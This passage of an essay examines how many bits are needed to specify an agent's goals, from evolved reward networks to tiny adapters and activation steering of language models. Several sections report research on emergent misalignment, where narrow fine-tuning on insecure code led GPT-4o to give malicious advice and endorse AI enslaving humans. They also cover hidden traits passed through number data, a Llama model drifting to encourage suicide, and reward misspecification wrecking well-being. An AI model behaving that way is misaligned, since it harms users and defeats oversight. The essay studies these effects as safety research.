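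Another long-term effect, called shielding, is a bigger problem for inferring an agent's values from its behaviour. Once agents acted well from birth, they no longer needed their evaluation networks to teach them. Selection then did little to remove mistakes from those networks, so agents could behave well while inheriting goals that were partly wrong. If the world changed and they had to learn again, they would presumably learn the wrong things.

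Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that learning can hide inherited faults in a similar way. In their simulations, learning kept populations alive where evolution alone led to extinction, but it also hid poorly adapted agents from selection.

Ackley and Littman published few of their settings and no statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of up to 2,000 steps for each strategy. They also tried replacing the networks with a pair of soft if-then rules, whose conditions can apply to varying degrees.

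| Strategy | Average survival with networks (steps) | Average survival with if-then rules (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps, slightly longer than evolved networks that couldn't learn. The ranking of the network strategies agrees with the 1991 results, but combining evolution with learning added only about 60 steps over learning alone. Trials of 2,000 steps were probably too short for good goals to evolve, and they were far too short to reproduce shielding.

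The if-then rules had a longer inherited evaluation part than the network did, so their success doesn't show that short inheritances work better. An evaluation network with 28 inputs has 28 weights, whereas two rules of the kind that Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe need 61 numbers. The form of the rules seems to have suited the task better.

### Inheriting what to do or how to do it

Ackley and Littman's agents inherited both goals and actions, which makes it hard to tell which would transfer better. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019), each new agent starts with random behaviour and inherits only a reward function. This function is a neural network with a memory of everything that has happened in the agent's life. The outer loop adjusts the network so that agents that learn from it score well on the real task over a lifetime.

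One task had three objects, A, B and C, whose values changed from life to life. A was worth anything from −1 to 1, B was always zero or less, and C was always zero or more. The learned reward led new agents to try A and C, settle on the better one and avoid B. In another version, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes (short rounds of play). The learned reward began to discourage the agent's current habit a few episodes before each swap, so that the agent could switch quickly.

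Zheng and colleagues compared passing on a learned reward with passing on two kinds of policy. RL² passes on a network already trained to explore and adapt, while MAML passes on starting weights that need only a little further training. When nothing about the agent changed, RL² did better than the learned reward, because its agents could already find their way around while agents given the learned reward were still moving at random.

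The ranking changed when the researchers altered the agent's body. When they reversed left and right, and also up and down, both inherited policies did badly, but new agents could still learn from the inherited reward. That reward also worked for agents that used a different learning algorithm and for agents with four additional diagonal moves, to which the old policies couldn't be applied. The reward depended on what the agent reached, not on which command took it there. The goal stayed the same in every test, so the experiment doesn't show how the reward would perform if the objects took on a new meaning.

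Zheng and colleagues' reward was a network with a lifelong memory and could well have as many parameters as a policy, so shorter length may not explain why goals transfer better than instructions. When they gave the reward network access only to the current step, performance fell. Transfer depended on what the inherited information was about. Neither they nor Singh and colleagues tried rewards of different lengths in a changed world, which would directly test whether length affects transfer.

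### Merging many learning rules into a few

Researchers have come closer to that test with learning rules. A Hebbian rule changes a connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. If their activities are x and y, a general form is

change in weight = η (Axy + Bx + Cy + D)

and the outer loop has to find five numbers, A, B, C, D and the learning rate η. *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, by Elias Najarro and Sebastian Risi, gave every connection its own rule and started each life with random weights. This inheritance was about five times longer than a list of finished weights. *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (2020) also reports what happened when the rules were shorter. In a car-racing game played from images, every version succeeded except the one that kept only A. Versions with more numbers took longer to find.

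Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, reduced the number of rules instead of simplifying each one. They evolved a controller for a simulated four-legged robot, repeatedly grouped similar rules, replaced each group with a single rule, and continued the evolution. This cut the number of rules from 12,288 to 384 and, at five parameters per rule, the number of parameters from 61,440 to 1,920. When they tested the controllers on 30 slightly altered robot bodies not used during evolution, the merged rules were more robust.

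Merging the rules cuts the number of parameters 32-fold but the number of bits only about twelvefold. At 32 bits per number, the original rules take about 2 million bits and the merged ones 61,000. But the merged description must also include a list of which of the 384 rules applies to each of the 12,288 connections. At 8.6 bits per connection, that list takes about 105,000 bits, more than the merged rules themselves, and brings the total to about 167,000. This is still the clearest case among these experiments of a shorter inheritance that transferred better. However, the inheritance describes how to learn to walk, and the robot's reward was the same throughout.

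*Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (2021) deliberately varied the length of the inheritance by fixing the number of rules in advance and trying a range of numbers. It predicted that fewer rules would generalise better. The search had trouble finding small sets of rules that worked at all, because it had to find the rules and assign connections to them at the same time, and neither could be done well without the other. Pedersen and Risi avoided this problem by starting with one rule per connection and merging them later. The negative result may therefore reflect how hard short inheritances are to find more than how well they transfer.

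*Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) says that merging takes a lot of computation and is hard to scale up, and proposes a different way to shorten the rules.

A rule can also look shorter than it is. *Evolving interpretable plasticity for spiking networks* searched for learning rules written as compact, readable formulas. A reviewer of the paper objected that the researchers had used a good deal of knowledge about the problem to choose the formulas' inputs by hand. Those inputs belong to the decoder, like the bird's count of steps since its last visit, so a receiver needs more information than the formula contains.

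### When search produces fixed behaviour

An outer loop that could produce a learner sometimes produces an agent that doesn't learn. In *Learning Not to Learn* (2020), Robert Lange and Henning Sprekeler found that whether this happens depends on how much environments differ, how complex the task is and how long the agent lives. Search produces fixed behaviour when the environment is always the same, and also when learning could help but the agent wouldn't live long enough to benefit.

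A small example shows why. Suppose patch A always yields 1 berry per visit. Patch B yields 2 berries per visit in a quarter of all lives and none in the rest, and an agent needs k visits to find out which. An agent that always goes to A collects T berries in a life of T visits. One that tries B first collects on average

¼ × 2T + ¾ × (T − k) = 1.25T − 0.75k

Trying patch B is better only if T, the number of visits the agent makes in its life, is greater than 3k, where k is the number of visits needed to judge B. If k is 10, an agent that makes fewer than 30 visits should inherit the habit of going to A and never try B. The habit takes 1 bit to specify if the decoder can already walk to either patch. It fails if the agent moves to a place where B is usually better, because an agent that never visits B can't discover this.

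A designer who wants an agent to keep learning therefore has to vary the environments in the outer loop and make each life long enough for the agent to benefit from what it learns.

### Learning algorithms discovered by machines

Recent searches cover far more varied environments than grids with food in the corners. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a computer could discover a whole learning rule, including alternatives to basic ideas people had developed over decades. The rule it found in toy worlds could also train agents to play Atari games, although not as well as the best rules designed by people.

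Five years later, a successor, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), used the outer loop to choose both what agents should predict and how they should learn from their predictions. Some of the resulting predictions anticipate large rewards or how varied the agent's future actions will be. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that a rule called Disco57, named after the 57 Atari games used to find it, scored 13.86 on those games, where 1 is the level of a human player. It outperformed earlier rules designed by hand and also worked in ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three sets of games not used in the search. Disco103, found using a more varied set of 103 environments, was stronger still.

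The improvement from Disco57 to Disco103 came with more varied training rather than a shorter rule. The rule is a neural network, so it isn't short like a formula. It also doesn't specify a goal, because the reward is each game's score. A learning rule that transfers to hundreds of games could help an agent pursue a bad reward as effectively as a good one.

Researchers disagree more about how best to run such searches than about whether they work. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted a severe lack of comparisons between methods. One newer approach uses language models to write and revise candidate algorithms as code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way, and *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that it found algorithms that beat the best existing ones in games with hidden information.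 Researchers can measure and limit the length of code, so they could use this approach to evolve reward functions of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 bits and compare them in worlds that the search had never used.

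## How few bits redirect a pretrained language model

The simulated animals in those searches started out knowing almost nothing. A pretrained language model has already learned from trillions of words, so a much shorter message can change what it does. Researchers have measured how short that message can be for skills such as arithmetic and translation. They have also found that small changes can make a model's general conduct much better or worse, which comes closer to measuring values.

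### The shortest program that adapts a model

Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated C(T_δ|θ), the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using a model's weights, which don't count toward the length. Any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound on this length. Some of their programs store a prompt with a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. Others store training examples and fine-tune the model on them. A third group stores an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modify the original ones. The model compresses the prompts and training examples, so text it predicts well takes up little space.

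On grade-school mathematics, the pretrained models alone scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2 percent. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the smaller OLMo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a human translation. On the third task, following checkable instructions such as writing only in lower case, performance peaked with programs slightly longer than 10⁷ bits, or about 1.25 megabytes.

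Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest. Further improvement took many more bits. OLMo3-32B reached 78.4 percent in mathematics with 1.2 million bits, only six points more than with a program about 1/275 as long, and even the largest programs did little better.

These counts include the program's code but leave out the model, the software libraries that run it and the search that found the program. The code for a prompt-based program took 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program used a prompt, as the shortest ones generally did, its compressed prompt took 654 bits, or 82 bytes. The translation prompt would have taken 36 bytes.

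A description length measures a message, not the work of composing it, so it makes sense to leave out the search. But the researchers could search because they had hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems with worked solutions, and a test for whether each answer was right. Someone looking for the 82 bytes that make a model behave well would need a comparable test of good behaviour.

### What pretraining and post-training contribute

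Short programs achieve little without a trained model. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues gave OLMo3-7B random weights, their best program scored 1.1 percent in mathematics, compared with 67.6 percent after pretraining. In instruction following, the best scores were 26.6 percent with random weights and 68.5 percent after pretraining.

However, a pretrained model may need a long program to reach its best score. OLMo3-7B needed about 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for following instructions. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, kept improving in mathematics until the program reached 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes), about the size of the model itself.

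Post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pretraining, removed most of this requirement. It made it easy for a short program to reach the good performance that pretraining had made possible. SmolLM3's best mathematics score rose from 58.4 to 82.8 percent with post-training, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further gain.

The OLMo3 developers had already supplied the missing bits in post-training, which used 45 billion tokens, or about 180 gigabytes. That data included training material for the same mathematics and instruction tests, which may explain part of the effect. A company that needs only a short prompt to make its model polite may have already trained it to be polite in post-training.

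The number of weights that fine-tuning changes is a poor guide to how much information it adds. Other researchers have compressed such changes to about 1 bit per weight, which would be 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. Yet the whole mathematics training set takes only about 30 million bits. Anyone with the original model, the training set and the training code could reproduce the change, so its description length can't be much more than 30 million bits. Likewise, if a company fine-tunes a model on a megabyte of examples of good conduct, the resulting change can be described in roughly a megabyte, however many billions of weights it affects.

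### A 26-byte update

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made adapters much smaller. A weight matrix W amplifies its input more in some directions than in others. Their method finds the strongest directions and learns how to recombine them:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V are calculated from W and describe its strongest directions. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many layers of the model can share. Sharing them can reduce the number of trained parameters to 13, or even to one. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters take 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

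With those 13 parameters, a version of Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion weights scored 91 percent on the same kind of grade-school mathematics. It is less clear how much of this was improvement, because the paper gives the model's original score as 76 percent in one place and 88.2 percent in another. Results on a broader set of six mathematics tests are easier to interpret:

| Parameters trained | Size at 16 bits each | Average score |
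|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.3% |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 50.1% |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | about 15 gigabytes | 55.2% |

An update of less than half a kilobyte produced 87 percent of the improvement from training every weight. The 208 bits for 13 parameters aren't directly comparable with the 4,358 bits for OLMo3-32B, because Morris and colleagues started with a model that had already gone through post-training and didn't count any code. In the experiments of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the code for an ordinary adapter took 8,376 bits, 40 times as much as the 13 parameters.

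Such small updates worked well only with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem and receives a reward for a correct answer. With 13 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91 percent and imitation of worked solutions reached 83. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95 and 84 percent, respectively. Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

Morris and colleagues hypothesize that a worked solution contains too much irrelevant information, and that the model has to learn all of its wording, layout and order of steps because nothing marks which of these matter. A reward indicates only whether the answer was right, which is at most 1 bit. With 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the set, the rewards carry at most 90,000 bits, all of them about success at the task.

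Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, in absolute terms, to come within 5 percent of what full training achieves. This would be expected if the update is a pointer to what the model has already learned, since the update has to supply less information when the model has learned more. Morris and colleagues likewise suggest that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and that training changed its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions.

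The type of model mattered too. Llama, from a different developer, needed about 500 parameters to reach 85 percent and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would mean it needed unusually few parameters. All the tests were in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Morris and colleagues don't know whether the result extends to subjects such as creative writing, and honesty and kindness are even harder to check.

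### When narrow training changes general conduct

The best evidence that small changes can alter something like a model's values is an accidental finding first reported in 2025. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected, but it also began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects and to assert that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

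In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selected set of open-ended questions 20 percent of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50 percent for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. There were few questions, and another language model judged the answers, so these rates don't predict how often such a model would cause harm in ordinary use.

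The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself. Training on the same answers didn't produce broad misalignment when the user in the examples asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Training on secure code didn't produce it either. A model that learns to insert flaws into a user's code without warning may be learning to act as the kind of character who would do that.

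Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a pretrained model with no post-training. The link between bad code and bad conduct in general therefore doesn't depend on a company teaching the model which conduct is bad. The model could have learned the link from ordinary text, since people who sabotage others in one way often mistreat them in other ways.

Other researchers found in 2025 that a very restricted change is enough. Betley and colleagues report that emergent misalignment still appears when training can alter the model only through a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of one column of numbers and one row:

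W′ = W + abᵀ

A matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns contains 25 million weights, but the adapter's vectors a and b together contain only 10,000 numbers, or 160,000 bits at 16 bits each. The adapter detects one pattern in the model's internal activity and adds another in response. Its 160,000 bits are an upper bound on the number required, and the experiments with 13 parameters suggest that far fewer could be enough.

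### Directions for character

One can also change a model's conduct without altering its weights. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern in that list, and researchers can steer the model by adding more or less of it:

new activations = old activations + c × d

where d is the direction and c is the strength.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a search for directions that became more active when GPT-4o became misaligned. The most influential one responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding this "misaligned persona" direction to the original model made it give misaligned answers. Subtracting it from misaligned models improved their behaviour, almost eliminating misalignment in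 the model trained on insecure code but helping less in one trained on bad legal information. At strengths that caused misalignment, steering with this direction also sometimes made answers incoherent.

Directions of this kind form very early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied copies of OLMo3-7B saved at different stages of training. They looked for directions for evil, flattery, rudeness and humour by comparing the model's average activations when it wrote in character with those when it wrote in the opposite character. Usable directions for evil, flattery and rudeness appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, after roughly 13 billion of about 6 trillion tokens, but the humour direction had barely emerged by the end.

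Directions for character traits taken from early in pretraining could still steer the finished model after post-training, even though they had changed considerably by then. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the earliest ones scored only about 0.3 against their final versions. An approximate direction was therefore enough to bring out the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the character traits and that post-training "only tunes" their strength.

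A pointer should also work for another receiver that shares the same list of concepts. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models works through a persona direction. They transplanted this direction into a model that shared only pretraining with the source model. Two models with the same pretraining have something like the shared numbered list that makes a 20-bit pointer to "elephant" possible.

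Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give the most extensive map of such characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three models play 275 roles, from engineer and tutor to ghost and trickster, and recorded the average activations for each. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 percent of the variation among roles. The most important direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards to professional ones such as reviewers and consultants. The models' usual character, the helpful assistant, was near the professional end. Only one model had a suitable pretrained version available, and nearly the same directions appeared in that version.

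If 19 directions are enough and each needs 8 bits to record its strength, specifying a character's position takes 152 bits. Those bits identify a character only for a model that already has the directions. They also leave out the remaining 30 percent of the variation, which could include differences that matter a great deal for safety.

### What a direction describes

People disagree about what these findings imply for human values. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that values are learnable only if they have few dimensions, and supports this with a calculation. Suppose the value of a situation is a weighted sum of k features:

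value = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

and a learner infers the weights by watching how a person acts. With 1,000 features and a need to plan about 100 steps ahead, a standard formula calls for at least 20 billion demonstrations. With ten features, it calls for about 200 times fewer. The commenter who cited emergent misalignment in support thought it might have a benign counterpart. If bad code, false medical advice and praise for Hitler all go together in a model, then training it to be good in many respects might make it good in others too.

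The elephant objection applies to this calculation, which assumes that the learner can already recognise every feature and needs only the weights. Ten weights at 16 bits each take 160 bits, but if φ₁ is fairness, those bits specify how much fairness counts without defining it.

Most of the experimental evidence fits the view that a direction selects a concept already in the model. The directions exist before fine-tuning, larger models need smaller updates, and short programs achieve almost nothing when the weights are random. The rank of an adapter or the number of directions therefore measures the length of a pointer to that concept and provides almost no evidence about the description length of the values themselves.

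The low-dimensional view is still right that when traits go together in a model, a few examples of one trait can change many others. A developer may therefore need far fewer examples of good conduct than a long list of values would suggest. But this depends on which traits go together. Human writing determined that pattern, and it need not match what people would endorse on reflection. For example, the main direction that Lu and colleagues found separates consultants from ghosts and bards, and a consultant isn't necessarily a better person than a bard. Subtracting a direction for villains makes a model less like a villain, but could leave much of good conduct unspecified.

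### How much of a model encodes goodness

The commenter who suggested a ceiling of 64 billion bits for a model's concept of goodness also proposed lowering it by measuring the fraction of the weights that deal with the concept. On this view, the description of goodness is in the weights that the direction activates, which record how goodness relates to everything else the model knows.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) that a model's ability to produce harmful answers depends on between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000 of its weights. Removing these weights greatly reduced harmful answers of many kinds, from malware to hate speech, and left most other abilities largely intact. In a model with 8 billion weights, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 weights, or about a million bits. Nobody has measured this for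 goodness.

Orgad and colleagues show that these weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, since a model that keeps only these weights stops working. We therefore can't conclude that a model's concept of harm takes a million bits.

The models could also still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The weights that mattered most for producing harmful answers, refusing, explaining and detecting harm were largely different. There may therefore be no single fraction of the weights for "goodness", because understanding what is good and acting on it may depend on different weights. This fits the distinction between knowing values and caring about them, which divided Barnett and Yudkowsky.

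The separation was also much clearer in models with safety training than in models without it. Safety training seems to concentrate the ability to produce harmful answers in fewer weights. If so, the fraction of weights would partly measure how training had arranged a concept, and a more scattered concept would appear larger without containing more information. When Orgad and colleagues tried the same method on factual knowledge, they couldn't separate it from other abilities at all.

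A better measure might be the difference that Vergara-Browne and colleagues use, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ|θ), where the task is to judge conduct as a thoughtful person would. The second term is the length of the pointer, and researchers can find upper bounds for it by experiment. The first term is the length of the shortest program that makes good moral judgements without a pretrained model, and nobody knows how to find a reasonably short program of this kind even for school mathematics.

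### Bad changes through the same channel

A channel that can improve a model with only a few bits can also make it worse with only a few. In steering, the difference can be a single bit, the sign of c. Adding the misaligned persona direction makes GPT-4o worse, and subtracting it makes a misaligned version better. A 1-bit error in a pointer can select the opposite character, whereas the same error in a long list of separate values might affect only one of them.

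Harmful training data may also be hard to recognize. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can become misaligned by training on number sequences written by a misaligned model. This happened even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Someone reading the data would see nothing objectionable, and could not detect the danger from the number of bits it contained.

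Repairing a model can take just as few examples. In OpenAI's experiments, a model misaligned by insecure code gave no misaligned answers after training on 120 examples of secure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a few hundred harmless examples are enough. Good examples can also protect a model during training. According to research that Betley and colleagues cite, misalignment appeared only when at least 75 percent of the coding examples were insecure. But GPT-4o had already gone through extensive post-training, so the 120 examples only had to restore a character it had recently had. Creating that character may take many more.

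More capable models may be easier to damage in this way. Qureshi (2026) summarises an interview in which Owain Evans, who co-discovered emergent misalignment, said that stronger models are more vulnerable to it. The higher rates in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also support this, as does the finding that larger models respond to smaller updates in mathematics.

A model's character can also change without training or deliberate steering. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to their assistant character when answering coding and how-to questions, but tended to move away from it in emotional conversations and when asked about their own nature. In one simulated conversation, a Llama model drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's activations within their normal range along the main direction reduced such responses without making it less capable.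 So even if a few bits can select a good character, the model may need continuing control to keep it.

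## When a short specification is also a robust one

A few hundred bits can give a pretrained model a new skill or a different character, but the change may not hold up on problems that nobody used to choose it. An old statistical argument, backed by a theorem, gives a reason to trust short descriptions more than long ones. Only 2¹⁰⁰ messages have 100 bits, whereas 2¹⁰⁰⁰ have 1,000 bits, so a search through the longer messages has far more chances to find one that fits the training examples by luck. Another argument, also backed by a theorem, seems to favour long descriptions, because a goal that leaves out a single thing people value can have terrible results.

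### A guarantee that depends on length

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned the first argument into a numerical guarantee for language models. They fine-tuned a model on tasks whose answers a computer can check. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's true average reward is no lower than its average reward in training minus

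gap = Δ (1 + 1/√n) √[ (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ]

Here m is the number of training prompts, and Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. n is the number of answers sampled per prompt, since the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. C is the number of bits needed to describe the change to the pretrained model. C ln 2 accounts for the choice among 2ᶜ possible descriptions, 2 ln C for marking where the description ends, and ln(2/δ) for the required confidence level.

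Take 10,000 training prompts, 95 percent confidence, rewards from 0 to 1 and many answers per prompt:

| Description of the change (bits) | Guaranteed gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 |
| 100,000 | 1.86 (no guarantee) |

If the model averages 0.90 in training, its true average is at least 0.84 with a 100-bit change and at least 0.71 with a 1,000-bit change. With 100,000 bits, the formula doesn't rule out any true average, however low, though the model may still do well.

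For long descriptions, the guarantee depends almost entirely on the number of training prompts per bit. A gap of 0.1 requires about 35 prompts per bit, and halving the gap requires four times as many. A value specification of 300,000 bits, the rough estimate for the rules of the hypothalamus, would therefore need about 10 million graded prompts for a gap of 0.1.

The formula counts only the length of the final description, so researchers can use as many resources as they like to find it. Zhu and colleagues first trained a large adapter without limiting its length. They then trained a tiny one, of the kind Morris and colleagues had introduced, to imitate it, and rounded each of its 3,984 numbers to one of five values. The resulting adapters took 3,426 bits for programming, 3,710 for general knowledge, 7,726 for mathematics and 7,987 for turning questions into database queries.

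With 440,000 to 2.5 million training tasks per subject, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the tiny adapters' actual accuracy and 9 to 51 points above that of the original 4-billion-weight model. An ordinary adapter on the same model was too long for any useful guarantee. Nobody has yet shown that such short changes work as well in much larger models.

C is a conditional description length, because the decoder already has the pretrained weights. The decoder must also be independent of the training cases. The guarantee would not strictly apply if the pretrained model had learned from some of the same problems, which is a real risk with public mathematics questions.

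### New situations need their own evidence

The guarantee covers only new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. For a different distribution, Zhu and colleagues need m′ graded cases from there, and with many answers per case the gap becomes

gap = Δ √[ ln(2/δ) / 2m′ ]

C no longer appears, so with 1,000 graded cases from the new setting, the gap is 0.04 whether the change took 100 bits or 100 billion, provided nobody used those cases to choose the change. A short description helps someone who has to judge a model by the examples that trained it, but it does not replace evidence from a new setting.

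Length also had little to do with transfer among the four adapters. The descriptions of the adapters trained on mathematics and on database queries differ in length by only 3 percent. The mathematics adapter improved the guaranteed score in all three other subjects, by as much as 25.9 points in general knowledge. The database adapter had the worst single result, a guaranteed score in mathematics 4 points below the original model's score.

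Graded cases from a new setting are harder to get for values than for mathematics, because somebody has to foresee the setting and be able to judge what happens there. An agent's actions also change the situations it will meet, and the guarantee doesn't extend to environments that shift after training. The guarantee also concerns an average, so a gap of 0.04 allows a disaster in one case out of a hundred.

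### Learning values from demonstrations

People who can't write down their values may still be able to demonstrate them. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving. Most drivers can't state exactly how they weigh keeping a safe distance against staying in the middle lane, but they can show someone how to drive.

Abbeel and Ng assume that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as the current lane and the distance to the next car. Their method adds up how much of each feature occurs in the demonstrations, with later moments counting for less, and looks for a policy that produces nearly the same totals. If the totals match, so does the reward, whatever the weights are, so the learner never has to discover the true weights. The following number of demonstrations is enough:

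m ≥ [ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² ] × ln(2k/δ)

With probability 1 − δ, the learner's total reward will then be at most ε below the driver's. Rewards matter for roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, where γ is the discount factor.

This is the formula behind the 20 billion demonstrations in *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, which sets ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05:

| How far ahead rewards matter | Demonstrations with 10 features | Demonstrations with 1,000 features |
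|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps | 120 million | 21 billion |

Having 10 features instead of 1,000 cuts the number by a factor of 177, which the essay rounds to 200. The essay concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values really takes the larger number.

But the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and fewer may be enough. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire proved a better bound for a similar method, with k only inside the logarithm. The weights add up to 1, so the error in the total reward can't exceed the largest error in any one feature, however many features there are. Looking 100 steps ahead, and if other sources of error are negligible, their formula gives about 108 million demonstrations for 10 features and 191 million for 1,000. That is less than a twofold difference,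 compared with 177-fold under the earlier formula. After consulting Abbeel, they wrote that they believed the same analysis also covered the earlier method.

Far fewer demonstrations were enough in practice. In a driving simulator with 15 features, Abbeel and Ng gave their program a single two-minute demonstration of each of five driving styles, and it learned to imitate all five. One style was to hit as many other cars as possible, and the method copied bad values like this as readily as good ones. Two minutes could be enough because the researchers had already chosen the features that mattered. They remark that a driver's true reward might be "personal happiness", which is easy to say in English but very hard to compute from the positions of cars.

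Someone who keeps smoking may want to smoke, or may want to be healthy but be bad at acting on it. A preference for simple explanations doesn't settle which is true. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that the simplest ways to divide behaviour into goals and planning include absurd ones, such as assuming that people always want exactly what they do. It also argues that the divisions people find reasonable are complex. The learner needs some assumptions about how people fall short of their goals, and observation can't supply them, so the specification has to include them. At least one critic thinks the argument is faulty and that simplicity might be enough.

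### How many dimensions preferences have

Several studies of the ratings used to train chatbots find few dimensions. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) split preferences into 2,048 components, ordered by how much variation each explained. Among the first 100, most of those that performed well came before the 40th. The essay on bottlenecks also cites an experiment in which four components, which explained about 15 percent of the variance, reproduced nearly the whole effect of preference training. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found that a fairly small set of preferences accounts for much of the variation between people. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) builds a low-dimensional structure into its model, so it adds little independent evidence.

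These studies measure variation, which is a poor guide to what people have in common. The study of binary ratings compares its result to eigenfaces, a small set of standard images that can be combined to approximate most human faces. Eigenfaces describe how faces differ, so a feature that all the photographs share has no effect on them. Likewise, if every rater objects to being poisoned but no chatbot answer offers to poison anyone, that objection has no effect on the ratings, even though it would matter a great deal for an agent that ran a water supply.

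Ratings can also underrepresent things that people do disagree about. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested reward models on several kinds of preference and found that none ranked high on all of them. The paper suggests that the training data may contain too little about some kinds, or that current training methods may not balance them well.

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* proposes a more direct test. If human values have about ten dimensions, predictions of a person's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and then level off. Even a clear result would not explain why human values have so few dimensions. One commenter pointed out that every effective learning algorithm needs a strong preference for simple solutions, so any simplicity in human values may not come from a narrow genetic channel.

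The same commenter's main objection, that a short reward function can train values that need a long description, also applies to the count of demonstrations. An adult who demonstrates good conduct is acting on learned values, so the relevant k is the number of features in those values. A short list of innate drives is no reason to expect k to be small.

### What happens to the things left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot whose reward covers only some of the L attributes of the world that people value. Having more of any one attribute makes people better off but uses up shared resources. The reward is the robot's only connection to what people want, and the robot keeps increasing it as far as it can.

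"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that a robot whose reward omits some of the attributes people care about will eventually bring their well-being down to any given level, however low, or below it, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every such reward if and only if, for each level of well-being, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse.

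Two goods are enough to show how this works. Suppose a clinic cares equally about the speed x and the care y with which it treats patients, so its well-being is x + y. Negative scores for care mean harm to patients. The clinic has 32 units of staff time, and

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 32

so each extra point of either good costs twice as much time as the point before. At first 14 units are idle. A robot that earns reward only for speed then takes the clinic through these states:

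| Stage | Speed | Care | Well-being |
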